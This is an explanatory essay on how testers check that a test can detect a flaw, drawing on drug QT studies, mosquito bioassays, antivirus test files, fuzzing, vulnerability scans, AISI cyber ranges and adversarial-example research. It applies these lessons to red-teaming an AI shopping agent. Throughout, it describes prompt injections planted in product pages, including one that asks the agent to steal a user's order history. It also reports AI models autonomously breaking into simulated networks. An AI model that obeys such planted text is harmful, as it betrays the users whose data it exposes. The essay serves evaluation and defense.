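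Täubel and colleagues used a cheaper check, the effect of lunch on the QTc, in a study that had no moxifloxacin group. They gave 32 volunteers a placebo and single doses of 500, 600 and 800 mg of E-52862, an experimental painkiller. The largest increase in QTc over placebo was 1.44 ms, and the highest upper bound for any dose was just under 7 ms, so the drug passed the 10 ms test. Meals reliably shorten the QTc, so measuring that change would show that the study could have detected an effect of the drug. The volunteers ate five hours after each dose, and their QTc was 8.1 ms shorter one hour after the meal and 7.2 ms shorter three hours after it.

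This control is clever because it comes from the same volunteers and the same ECGs as the drug result. It shows that the recorders and readers could detect a change of 7 or 8 ms, and blood samples separately confirmed that the drug had reached the bloodstream. But the meal shortened the interval, whereas the worry about drugs is that they lengthen it. The team also chose its statistical models after the original study report was complete, although the statistician who wrote the analysis plan had not seen the details of the results. Täubel and colleagues noted that no method had yet been accepted as a replacement for moxifloxacin.

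Regulators still let a company make a weaker claim if it has neither a positive control nor reassuring laboratory studies. FDA describes a "reluctance to conclude a lack of an effect" in that situation, but accepts that a drug whose upper bound is below 10 ms is unlikely to have a true average effect as large as 20 ms. A red team without a baseline could likewise say that its agent probably doesn't give way to this attack most of the time, if it has checked that the attack text reaches the agent and that the scorer works.

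### Mosquitoes that ought to die

Public health agencies test whether an insecticide still kills mosquitoes. These tests resemble red-teaming more closely than drug trials do, because the insecticide is a kind of attack and the testers want to know whether the target withstands it. If the mosquitoes survive, they may be resistant, or the insecticide may never have reached them in a form that could kill.

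WHO's *Standard operating procedure for testing insecticide susceptibility of adult mosquitoes* (2022) describes one version of the test. Technicians coat the inside of glass bottles with a measured amount of insecticide and put 25 female mosquitoes in each for an hour. They then move the mosquitoes to paper cups and, for most insecticides, count the dead 24 hours later. If at least 98% have died, the population is susceptible. The related tube test uses treated paper instead of coated glass. LITE's *WHO tube bioassay* page gives the same threshold for susceptibility, and classes a population as resistant if fewer than 90% die and as possibly resistant if the result falls in between.

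Insecticide resistance tests use a standard dose, called the discriminating concentration, which researchers choose by testing mosquitoes known to be susceptible. This dose kills nearly all susceptible mosquitoes, so survivors in a wild sample suggest resistance. According to MESA's *Updated WHO guidance for monitoring resistance in mosquito vectors*, the most recent large study of this kind tested 18 insecticides on susceptible strains of seven mosquito species.

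That inference depends on the bottle being as deadly as it should be, and many mistakes can make it less deadly. Clothianidin and some other insecticides crystallize if a technician dissolves them in acetone alone, and mosquitoes absorb very little insecticide in that form. If a technician opens a refrigerated stock bottle before it has warmed up, water can condense inside and break down the insecticide. In either case, the mosquitoes would survive and might look resistant.

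Every test includes bottles without insecticide as a negative control. If more than 20% of the mosquitoes in those bottles die, the technicians discard the test and repeat it. If between 5% and 20% die, they correct the result with Abbott's formula:

$$\text{corrected mortality} = \frac{\text{treated} - \text{control}}{100 - \text{control}} \times 100$$

If 91% die in the treated bottles and 10% in the untreated ones, the corrected death rate is (91 − 10)/(100 − 10), or 90%. A red team could make the same correction if its scorer reported thefts on pages with no planted text, but fixing the scorer would be better.

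The negative control cannot reveal a bottle that fails to kill, so the technicians also need mosquitoes that should die, which laboratories keep in colonies. The Kisumu strain, from Kenya, has been in a Liverpool laboratory since 1975 and remains susceptible because nobody exposes it to insecticide. If the Kisumu mosquitoes die and the wild ones survive in bottles from the same batch, poor coating is unlikely to explain the survival.

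The WHO bottle procedure requires this comparison only for one insecticide, chlorfenapyr. Chlorfenapyr works more slowly than the others, so technicians wait 72 hours before counting dead mosquitoes. It is also sensitive to conditions, so they must discard the test if the temperature goes outside 25 to 29 °C. For the other insecticides, the procedure relies on the standard dose and careful preparation, much as a non-inferiority trial relies on evidence from past trials and good conduct. In *Reviewing the WHO Tube Bioassay Methodology*, Praulins, McDermott and colleagues (2022) found that 44% of the 61 publications they reviewed had tested only field mosquitoes, with no laboratory strain for comparison.

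WHO has since tightened the definition for chlorfenapyr. *Updates for insecticide resistance monitoring*, a notice from June 2026, classes a population as susceptible when at least 98% die in one test, provided that at least 98% of the susceptible sample also die in each test by the same time. Attaching the control to this finding is a little odd, because a bottle that has killed nearly every wild mosquito is evidently deadly. The control matters more when the wild mosquitoes survive, because a health ministry might then spend money on a different insecticide.

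Praulins and colleagues also showed that a small change in procedure can make susceptible mosquitoes look resistant. They exposed the Kisumu strain to a dose of permethrin that should kill about half. With 15 to 30 mosquitoes in each tube, about 50% died. With only 10, the figure was 7%, rising to 15% after they repeated the experiment to even out the sample sizes. Their explanation is that most mosquitoes in an uncrowded tube can settle on the mesh or the door and avoid the treated paper, whereas those in a crowded tube keep disturbing each other and land on it. Similarly, an agent that answers from search results without opening the product pages never encounters the planted paragraph.

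They could see this because they used a weak dose. The discriminating concentration of permethrin is about 17 times stronger, and susceptible strains often had 100% mortality in the publications they reviewed. A control that always gives 100% mortality will detect paper with no insecticide, but it may not detect paper that has lost half its insecticide. ICH has the same concern about a QT control whose effect is too large.

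Testers also cannot take the control's usual result from another laboratory. The publications in the review included several tests that exposed one resistant strain, Tiassalé 13, to the same dose of permethrin for one hour. The share of mosquitoes that died ranged from 3.4% in one study to 78% in another. Colonies with the same name may have diverged after years in different laboratories, or the tests may have differed in unreported ways.

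### What carries over to attacks on models

Red teams can use the basic design with little change, but they will find its finer conditions harder to meet. Regulators agreed on 5 ms because they had records of which drugs had caused torsade. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often an agent may obey a planted instruction before customers are harmed, so a red team has to choose a rate itself, and it should do so before it sees the results.

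Red teams also have no control as well studied as moxifloxacin. Analysts have pooled data on that drug from 20 thorough QT studies, so a company knows roughly what effect to expect when it gives the drug to a new group of volunteers. The usual success rate of attacks on a susceptible model depends on the attack, the pages and the tools, and most red teams build these from scratch. Choosing a comparison model therefore takes more judgment than choosing a control drug. A team can partly compensate by keeping one baseline and one set of attacks fixed across its tests, so that it notices when the success rate drops without explanation.

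The high-exposure exception doesn't transfer well to red-teaming. Doses are measured in standard units and a drug's effect usually grows with its dose, so a company that tests at twice the exposure knows it has run a stronger test. Attacks have no such scale, because a longer or more forceful paragraph may be less effective against a model or more likely to set off a guard.

The largest difference is that an attacker can adapt to the defenses, while a drug or insecticide stays the same. The moxifloxacin in next year's study will be the same molecule. Resistance can spread through mosquito populations after years of spraying, which is why health agencies keep testing, but the insecticide does not change in response. An attacker can rewrite a planted paragraph once it stops working, and the team then needs new attacks, and new runs on the baseline, to test the agent again.

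## How security testers check that their tests can find a flaw

Security testers have long had to interpret tests that find nothing. A virus scanner may find nothing because the disk is clean or because somebody switched the scanner off. To check, testers often run the test on a known threat or flaw and see whether it is detected. How much they learn depends on how closely the known threat or flaw resembles the unknown ones they are worried about.

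### A harmless file that scanners should flag

The simplest known threat is a file 68 characters long. Members of CARO, an informal group of antivirus researchers, wrote it in the early 1990s, and the European antivirus institute EICAR published it. The file is a working program that only prints a message containing its own name. Most virus scanners treat it as a virus because their makers agreed that they should. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* (2006) compares testing with real viruses to setting fire to an office dustbin to test the smoke detector.

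The EICAR test file contains only ordinary typed characters, so a helpdesk operator could read it over the telephone to a customer, who would type it in and save it. If the antivirus scanner flagged the file, the scanner was running. Users can also see which warnings appear and whether the system administrator receives an alert. EICAR also supplies the file in a zip archive and in a zip within a zip, to test how many layers of archive a scanner checks.

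Detecting the test file does not prove that a scanner is properly configured, or even that it detects any real viruses, according to *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016) by AMTSO, an industry standards group. Scanners recognize the file by matching an exact string of characters, so a scanner with a virus list ten years out of date could pass. The file doesn't test the more general methods, such as watching how a program behaves, that scanners use to catch much of today's malware.

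A scanner's failure to detect the EICAR test file is also ambiguous, since the scanner may be off or badly configured, or its maker may never have adopted the convention. A worm called Bat/Bwg.a@MM exploited the file by beginning with the same 68 characters, and many scanners at first mislabeled it as the harmless test file. In 2003, EICAR and the antivirus companies tightened the definition to allow only a little blank space after the string.

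A red team could build something similar for the shopping agent by planting a harmless request in the product pages that asks any AI reading them to end its answer with the word "teapot". If the answer ends with "teapot", the page reader delivered the text and the text changed what the model wrote. The team would still not know whether the scorer can detect a stolen order history, or whether any model would obey an instruction to steal one. A well-trained agent might reasonably add "teapot" to its answer but refuse to steal the order history.

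### Planted bugs

Programmers can check their tests by planting flaws that look more like real ones. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and runs the program's tests on every copy. Suppose a shop offers free shipping on orders of $50 or more, and the tool changes "50 or more" to "more than 50". Tests with orders of $20 and $80 pass on both versions, so they miss the planted bug. Only a test with an order of exactly $50 catches it.

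The altered copies are called mutants, and the share that the tests catch is the mutation score:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants caught}}{\text{mutants made} - \text{equivalent mutants}}$$

An equivalent mutant behaves the same as the original program, so no test can catch it, and the score excludes it. If a tool makes 200 mutants, 20 of them equivalent, and the tests catch 153, the score is 153 out of 180, or 85%. People usually have to identify equivalent mutants by hand, which is slow.

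A high score shows that the tests can detect small errors of the kind the tool makes. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined whether this carries over to real mistakes, using 357 faults from five open-source programs. For 73% of them, the tests that exposed the fault also caught mutants that the other tests had missed. That is a fairly good match, but it did not hold for the other 27%. A mutation tool can only alter existing code, so it is little help when the programmer has left out a necessary check.

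Fuzzing has the same problem and more closely resembles red-teaming. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and detects crashes. If a day of fuzzing produces no crash, the program may be sound, or the inputs may all have failed its first format check.

Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, examined the experiments in 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in all of them. Fuzzers make random choices, so their results vary from run to run, yet many papers reported too few runs or no statistical test. Many also counted crashes instead of bugs. Klees and colleagues fuzzed one program themselves and found that 57,142 crashing inputs, which a common method treated as distinct, came from just nine bugs. They recommended longer and repeated runs, and more use of programs with known bugs, because testers can't tell what a fuzzer missed unless they know which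 bugs are there.

*SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (Schloegel, Bars et al., 2024) reviewed 150 papers published between 2018 and 2023 and found that many still disregarded the guidance on statistical tests.

Programs with known bugs are easier to get now that tools can plant bugs automatically. *LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016) finds parts of the input that a program reads but hardly uses, and adds code that corrupts memory if those parts hold a particular value. Its best-known test set has more than 2,000 such bugs in four small programs. At first, two existing tools found fewer than 2% of them. By 2019, Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues had built a fuzzer, Redqueen, that found nearly all of them. Redqueen was a real advance, but it was especially good at working out the values a program compares its input with, and *LAVA*'s bugs are triggered by such values.

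For *Magma* (2020), Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer instead put 118 real bugs that developers had already fixed back into current versions of seven widely used pieces of software. They also added code that records whether a fuzzer reached the faulty part of the program and whether it met the conditions that trigger the fault. A fuzzer can reach the faulty code without triggering the fault. It can also trigger the fault without detecting it, because not every fault causes a crash. A red team could likewise record separately whether the planted paragraph reached the model, whether the model acted on it and whether the scorer detected that.

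Finding planted bugs does not reliably predict finding real ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) ran eight fuzzers for more than 80 years of processor time on 20 programs that contained both planted bugs and 50 known real bugs. The fuzzers found many of the planted bugs and none of the real ones, probably because the planted bugs lay much closer to the parts of a program that fuzzers usually explore. Someone who saw only the results for planted bugs would have greatly overestimated how well a clean run shows that a program has no real bugs. Researchers who plant adversarial examples for attacks on image classifiers, or train language models to have a known flaw, run the same risk.

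AI systems that look for security flaws can show a similar gap. Irregular, a security company, reports in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 medium and hard exercises in a set called Atomic, but only 19 of 197 challenges on real systems with no planted bugs. Real systems may be harder, but the perfect score on the exercises was still a poor predictor of the model's success rate on real software.

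### Clean scans from a scanner that was shut out

Companies also run vulnerability scanners, which probe computers for known weaknesses such as missing updates. A scanner that cannot reach a computer finds no weaknesses on it, and a careless reader may conclude from the empty report that the computer is secure.

The payment card industry has had to write rules about this because businesses need clean scans to comply with its security standard. According to the *ASV Resource Guide* (2024) from PCI SSC, the council that maintains the standard, a business must show passing scans of its internet-facing systems at least once every three months. An approved scanning vendor, a company qualified by the council, must perform them. If a shop's firewall detects the vendor's probes and blocks them after ten seconds, the scan finds nothing only because most of the probes never reached the shop's systems.

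Under an older version of the rules, which the scanning company Qualys quotes, businesses were supposed to set their intrusion prevention systems to accept traffic from the vendor's address. If they couldn't, the vendor had to scan from a location where the system would not interfere. The current standard, as WithPCI reproduces it, lists scan interference among the matters the vendor and the business should work out together.

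The council's *Approved Scanning Vendors Program Guide* was first issued in 2010, and later editions classify a scan as inconclusive if an active defense blocked or filtered it. The customer can temporarily change its settings and have the vendor scan again, or give the vendor written evidence that nothing blocked the scan. If the problem remains unresolved, the vendor must report the scan as failed. The customer therefore has to show that the scan worked.

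Blocking the scanner counts in favor of the shop's defenses as a whole, but the firewall might not block a criminal. The scanner sends many probes from a known address, while a criminal can go slowly and change addresses. The weak server behind the firewall also stays weak, and becomes exposed if somebody changes the firewall's settings. Likewise, when a guard blocks an attack, testers don't learn whether the model behind it would have resisted.

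A failed login can also produce a falsely clean report. From outside, a scanner can detect only what a computer exposes over the network. With a password, it can log in and list the installed programs and their versions. Suppose a server is missing 40 updates, only two of which can be detected from outside. If the password has expired, the scanner may continue without logging in and report two problems. Some scanners, including the widely used Nessus, add a warning that the login failed. Like a missing control line on a rapid test, the warning shows that the test did not work properly. Version 4.0 of the payment card standard requires businesses to log in when they scan their internal systems, and to record any system that cannot accept a login.

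A clean scan with full access and a working login is decent evidence that a computer has none of the weaknesses on the scanner's list. It provides little evidence about weaknesses nobody has cataloged, or about mistakes in software the business wrote for itself.

### A test network with no planted way in

The UK AI Security Institute tests how well AI models can attack computer networks by having them try to break into simulated networks, called cyber ranges, without human help. The tester can learn about either the attacking model or the target network from such a test.

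Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, notes that the institute built a weak path into its earlier ranges. The path works as a positive control because the testers know that a capable attacker could get in. If a model fails, the most likely reason is that it isn't good enough. For example, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that no model had beaten an industrial range called Cooling Tower until a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

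The AI Security Institute did not build an attack path into its hardest range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, so an attacker who fails there may be weak, or there may be no way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 12 and all 11 of their completed runs, respectively. An unrelated fault cut off GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, and the institute sensibly did not count it as a failed attack.

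The institute had expected the range to last much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. However, several conditions limit what the result says about real companies:

- The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not describe the versions that the public uses.
- The network had automated defenses, but no security staff or AI system watched for intruders and responded.
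- It was small, with no cloud services and no real users. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that its software updates dated from before September 2026, and that the institute had to turn off one of Windows's protections for technical reasons.
- A setup error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. They still had no login details, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute likened their position to that of an attacker who already had a foothold.

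GPT-5.6 Sol's failures showed only that this model could not break into Zero Energy with the time, budget and instructions it had. According to Thesis9, the institute thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. Before the Astra runs, somebody could have cited the failures as evidence that the network was secure, but those runs showed that there was at least one way in. The failures could not even show that the range worked, because GPT-5.6 Sol would also have scored zero if a fault had made the goal impossible to reach.

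A stronger attacker on the same network settled the question. More attempts with the same model would not have helped much. Using a stronger attacker differs from using a susceptible baseline, where the attack stays the same and the target is weaker. For Zero Energy, a susceptible baseline would have meant running GPT-5.6 Sol against a copy of the network with a planted weakness. If it had got in, its failures on the real range would have shown that Zero Energy was harder to break into than the copy, but not that a better attacker would fail.

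The setup error affects each result differently. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, its failures are a worse sign for the model, because its task was easier than intended. The Astra models' successes are weaker evidence about the network as designed, because the outward-facing systems never had to keep them out. A successful attack proves that there was a way into the network as it was set up, so testers also need to check that the setup was what they intended. The institute plans to include two starting points in the next version of the range, one outside the network and one inside it, so that it can test each separately.

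### Connected tests and sensitive tests

A test is connected if its input can change its result. The EICAR file, a successful login and the word "teapot" all show this with little effort, and a red team can repeat such checks before every batch of attacks. A test is sensitive if it would probably find the kind of flaw that the testers are worried about. Testers can show sensitivity only with known flaws that resemble the unknown ones, including some that are hard to find, and the fuzzing results suggest that such flaws are difficult to make.

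In the earlier formula, a connection check mainly raises $v$, the probability that the channel was open. Sensitivity also depends on $q$, the chance that one attempt succeeds against a vulnerable model. If the attack would work on a vulnerable agent only once in 10,000 attempts, 200 failures barely change the odds that the agent is robust, even if the channel is certainly open.

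## Tests that check the attack: lessons from image classifiers

An image classifier is a model that names what a picture shows. In 2013, researchers reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier give the wrong answer, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. A picture altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Over the next decade, researchers published hundreds of defenses, usually with results in which attacks on the defended classifier mostly failed. Other researchers then broke nearly all of these defenses with stronger attacks. Researchers gradually learned to check the attack before trusting the defense, and some of their checks are more demanding than running the attack on a weak model.

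To test a defense, a researcher first decides how much the attacker may change each picture. A common limit, $\varepsilon = 8/255$, lets each color value move by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The researcher then searches within that limit for an altered picture the classifier gets wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures the classifier still gets right under attack. A high robust accuracy therefore mostly reflects failed attacks, like the 200 failed attacks on the shopping agent.

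Searching at random seldom works. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that a million random tries have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. Strong attacks usually follow the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change to each color value would change the classifier's error. The attack moves every value slightly in the direction that raises the error, recalculates the gradient and repeats, perhaps 100 times. The standard version, projected gradient descent (PGD), is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker can see inside the model. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers.

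### Gradient masking

A defense can defeat this search without making the classifier any safer. If the gradient is zero, random or misleading, the attack fails even though adversarial examples exist within the limit. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Thermometer encoding, a defense from 2018, replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten digits, a value of 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. A tiny change to the value usually leaves all ten digits the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The defense's designers built an attack specifically for it, which left the classifier with 50% accuracy. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reduced the accuracy to 0%. Their attack used the real encoding to get the classifier's answers, but a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient.

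Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defenses at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to resist white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their claimed robustness.

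Randomness can also mask a gradient. One of the seven defenses resized each picture by a random amount and added random padding, so a gradient calculated for one random choice was unreliable for the next. The designers' strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed a more thorough attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random choices, and accuracy fell to zero.

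A test on an ordinary, undefended classifier would probably not have revealed these problems. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) notes that white-box attacks could generally break undefended image classifiers completely. Such a test would have shown that the attack software and the scoring worked. But the defended classifier lacked the usable gradient that the undefended one had. In the earlier formula, $v$ was close to 1, but $q$ was close to 0 for a vulnerable classifier with this defense, so a million more attempts might have found nothing. Testing a susceptible system without the defense cannot show whether the defense has disabled the attack while leaving the weakness in place.

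### The 2019 checklist

Masked gradients leave symptoms, and some were visible in the original papers. The thermometer encoding paper also tested the defense combined with adversarial training, and reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but 67% on adversarial examples made on a different model, without the defended classifier's gradient. The white-box attacker knows more about the classifier, so its attack should have reduced accuracy at least as much. Athalye and colleagues later reduced accuracy to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone.

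Carlini and colleagues turned symptoms like this into a checklist. Several of its items compare an attack with a stronger or weaker version of itself:

| Check | Expected result | Likely fault otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Let the attack change the picture without limit | It always succeeds | The search is stuck, or somebody has set it up wrongly |
| Raise the limit gradually | Success rises | The search cannot use the extra room |
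| Compare an attack of many steps with one of a single step | Many steps do better | The longer search gets stuck early |
| Compare with black-box attacks and random noise | The gradient attack does better | The defense masks the gradient |
| Double the number of steps | Success stays the same | The attack stopped too soon |

An attack with no limit on how much it can change a picture should always succeed, because the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Even changing each pixel by at most half the full color range is enough to turn any picture solid gray, and then no classifier can do better than guessing. If a classifier seems to resist such changes, that is evidence that the attack is broken.

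Another check is to attack a similar model with the defense removed. Designers often add some parts to make a classifier robust and others to repair the side effects. Carlini and colleagues suggest removing only the parts meant for security. If the attack still fails, something not meant to provide security is probably blocking it. If a defense's strength is adjustable, researchers can also turn it down and check that the attack starts to work.

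Researchers who invent a new attack for a particular defense should show that it can succeed against at least one model. Carlini and colleagues warn that it is easy to design an attack that would never succeed against any model. They recommend trying it on defenses that others have already broken, or on a model built to be weak. This positive control can detect a useless attack, but not one that works elsewhere and fails on the new defense because of a masked gradient.

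Carlini and colleagues call their own list "neither necessary nor sufficient". Some useless defenses would probably satisfy every item, and adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses then known, failed at least one. Athalye and colleagues had described five similar symptoms of masked gradients, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that researchers had begun to treat these as a conclusive test. Popovic and colleagues argue that adding random noise to a defense can mask gradients without producing the symptoms.

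Researchers still rely on these comparisons. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) defends a new method partly by showing that attacks with more steps do better against it. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with a gradient-free attack and finds PGD stronger on all but one type of model, which it reports as a case of gradient masking. The comparison was useful for that type because it revealed a problem with the PGD test. For the other types, it ruled out only the faults that would have made PGD the weaker attack.

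### Warning signs during an attack

The checklist did not end the problem. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, report that researchers mostly neglected it because it was hard to apply, and that 13 defenses published after it again had flawed evaluations. They wrote software that monitors an attack and raises a flag in any of six situations:

- The gradient is zero, or the computer cannot calculate it.
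- Tiny random changes to the picture change the classifier's error by 10% or more on average, so the gradient is an unreliable guide.
- The attack found an adversarial example partway through, but returned a later picture that is not one.
- The attack was still making progress when it ran out of steps.
- The altered picture fools a stand-in model that the attacker used for the search, but not the defended one.
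- The attack fails even with no limit on the changes.

The third fault is a programming error, which Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD attacks of the four most widely used software libraries. An attack with this error can succeed and still be counted as a failure, much as a scorer can miss a stolen order history.

They tried the flags on seven published defenses whose original tests had reported robust accuracies between 32% and 95%. After they fixed the faults in those tests, no defense kept a robust accuracy above 9%. For one defense, which combined several models, increasing the attack from 10 steps to 100 was enough to reduce robust accuracy from 48% to zero. To check that a sound attack would not raise the flags, they also ran a sound version of PGD on an undefended classifier and an adversarially trained one. Neither attack raised a flag, and the robust accuracies were 0% and 48%,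 respectively.

Six other defended classifiers, most of them from a widely used public benchmark, triggered the last flag. Even with no limit on how much they could change a picture, the standard attacks failed on between two and ten of the ten pictures tested. These failures are a reason to distrust the reported accuracies, but a better attack might have lowered them only a little. The absence of flags doesn't show that a classifier is robust, either. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but cannot show that a program has none.

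### The binarization test

All of these indicators passively look for signs that something went wrong. In 2022, Zimmermann and colleagues proposed an active test, which plants a weakness in the defended classifier and checks whether the attack finds it. They call it the binarization test because it turns the classifier into one with only two possible answers.

The test makes use of the way most classifiers are built. Every layer except the last forms a feature extractor, which turns the picture into a list of numbers. The last layer, the readout, turns those numbers into an answer. For each test picture, the researchers do the following:

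1. They keep the defended classifier's feature extractor exactly as it is.
2. They collect points from the allowed region, meaning the pictures that the attacker could produce within the limit. In most of their tests they used the original picture, 999 random variations from inside the region and one point on its edge, where every color value had changed by the full amount.
3. They pass all of these through the feature extractor and train a new readout to answer 0 for the inside points and 1 for the edge point. If it cannot separate them perfectly, they skip that picture.
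4. They run the original attack on the new classifier, and count a success if it finds any point in the allowed region that gets a 1.
5. They give a random search about as many tries as the attack had, to see how hard the task was.

If $f^*$ is the feature extractor, $g$ the new readout, $x_c$ the original picture and $x_b$ the edge point, the new classifier $h$ satisfies

$$h(x) = g(f^*(x)), \qquad h(x_c) = 0, \qquad h(x_b) = 1, \qquad \lVert x_b - x_c \rVert_\infty = \varepsilon$$

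The last condition means that the largest change to any color value is exactly $\varepsilon$. The edge point is therefore within the limit and gets a different answer from the original picture, so it is an adversarial example by construction. If an attack finds no adversarial example, it has missed at least this one.

This control can detect gradient masking because the new classifier keeps the defended feature extractor, including anything in it that disrupts the gradient. Some weak attacks also fail when a classifier's raw scores are very large or very small, so the researchers scale the new readout to match the range of the old one.

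The score is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 pictures and required a score of at least 95% to pass. A pass is stronger evidence when the planted example was harder to find. The task gets harder with more inside points and easier with more edge points. The researchers can also move the boundary between the two answers. They usually put it 99.9% of the way from the nearest inside point to the edge point, measured in the feature extractor's numbers, which leaves a very small target.

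A weak attack can pass an easy test, just as a QT study can detect a very large drug effect and still miss a small one. A test that is too hard can fail an attack that would have broken the real defense. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack scores almost 100%. If random search does about as well on that version, the attack's score is not evidence that it is strong. If the attack does not score almost 100% on any version, it has failed the test.

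### Defenses that reject suspicious pictures

Some defenses add a detector, a separate program that rejects pictures it flags as adversarial, much as a guard blocks text before it reaches a language model. The attack must then both fool the classifier and get past the detector, so Zimmermann and colleagues use two versions of the test.

The regular test uses an edge point that the detector accepts, so at least one adversarial example is guaranteed to get past the detector. But the designers tuned the detector for the original task, and it may reject almost nothing in the new one, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass the test.

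The inverted test reverses the detector's decisions, so it accepts pictures it would normally reject. The edge point is now one that the unmodified detector would flag, and the attack has to find such a picture. An attack that passes both tests is probably using the detector's response to guide its search, since it can move toward acceptance or rejection as needed. An attack that ignores the detector should fail at least one test.

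Zimmermann and colleagues studied one defense whose designers had reported 99% robust accuracy using an attack that targeted only the classifier. That attack scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues then built an attack that also imitated the internal features of an ordinary picture, so that the detector would accept the result. The new attack scored 99% and reduced the defense's robust accuracy to below 12%.

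### What the test caught and missed

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defenses, three of which used detectors. The original attacks failed the test for 11 of the defenses. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

In the lowest score they describe in detail, the attack found the planted example in only 4% of the pictures. The defense had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%. The score was low because the evaluation mishandled batch normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a network using running averages. Those averages should stay constant after training, but the evaluation kept updating them, so the classifier behaved differently during the attack. When the researchers held the averages constant and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 100%. The same attack reduced the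 defense's robust accuracy to 1% or less.

Two flawed evaluations passed the binarization test. In one, the attack pushed each picture away from the classifier's answer instead of from the correct answer. If the classifier had mistaken a cat for a dog, the attack could correct the mistake. The test cannot catch this flaw, because the new classifier always starts with the right answer. Zimmermann and colleagues compare the flaw to calling working software with the wrong settings. In the other evaluation, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to reveal anything.

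An attack can also fail the test and still break a defense. Zimmermann and colleagues tested the improved attacks that had broken the 13 defenses, and four of those attacks scored below 95%. A failed test is therefore a reason to distrust reported robustness, but not to dismiss the attack's successes.

Eleven out of 13 is a good catch rate, but all 13 defenses turned out to be weak, so it does not show how often the test would reject a sound evaluation of a robust classifier. The planted example may also differ from the adversarial examples that a defense leaves behind. Fuzzing researchers have the same concern about planted bugs. Zimmermann and colleagues describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient.

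The test also requires access to the model's internals, because the tester must separate the feature extractor from the readout and train a new readout. An outside red team that can only send inputs to a company's product cannot run it. The researchers designed the test for readouts that compute a weighted sum of the features, as most do. Other designs need a modified version, and for some designs the test may be impossible.

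### Evaluations since 2022

*Ensemble everything everywhere*, a defense from 2024, combined a classifier's judgments from several layers and several noisy versions of each picture. Its designers had seemingly good evidence that it did not mask gradients. When they ran an unlimited attack from a blank image toward the target "cat", it produced catlike features. The defense also did well against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning.

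In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) ran the binarization test, and the original attack scored only 60%. They then searched for adversarial examples on a version of the defense that averaged the layers' judgments more simply, calculating the gradient over many random draws, and tried those examples on the real defense. Robust accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on one set of pictures and from 48% to 14% on another. The unlimited attack had produced convincing images, but this didn't show that it could find the small changes that fool the defense.

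Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, discovered that the attack in the first version of this re-evaluation had made changes up to ten times larger than allowed. In the corrected version, one program saves the altered pictures and a separate one checks them against the original defense. A red team could similarly guard against false successes by having a separate program replay each recorded theft.

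Programming errors have continued to make defenses look robust. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes a defense called Sabre, whose evaluation used the smooth-ramp method that Athalye and colleagues invented to overcome masked gradients, although the method wasn't needed there. Once it was removed, the attack broke the defense. Sabre's designers then changed the defense to round the color values, which made the method necessary, and adding it back gave the attack a 100% success rate on one set of color pictures.

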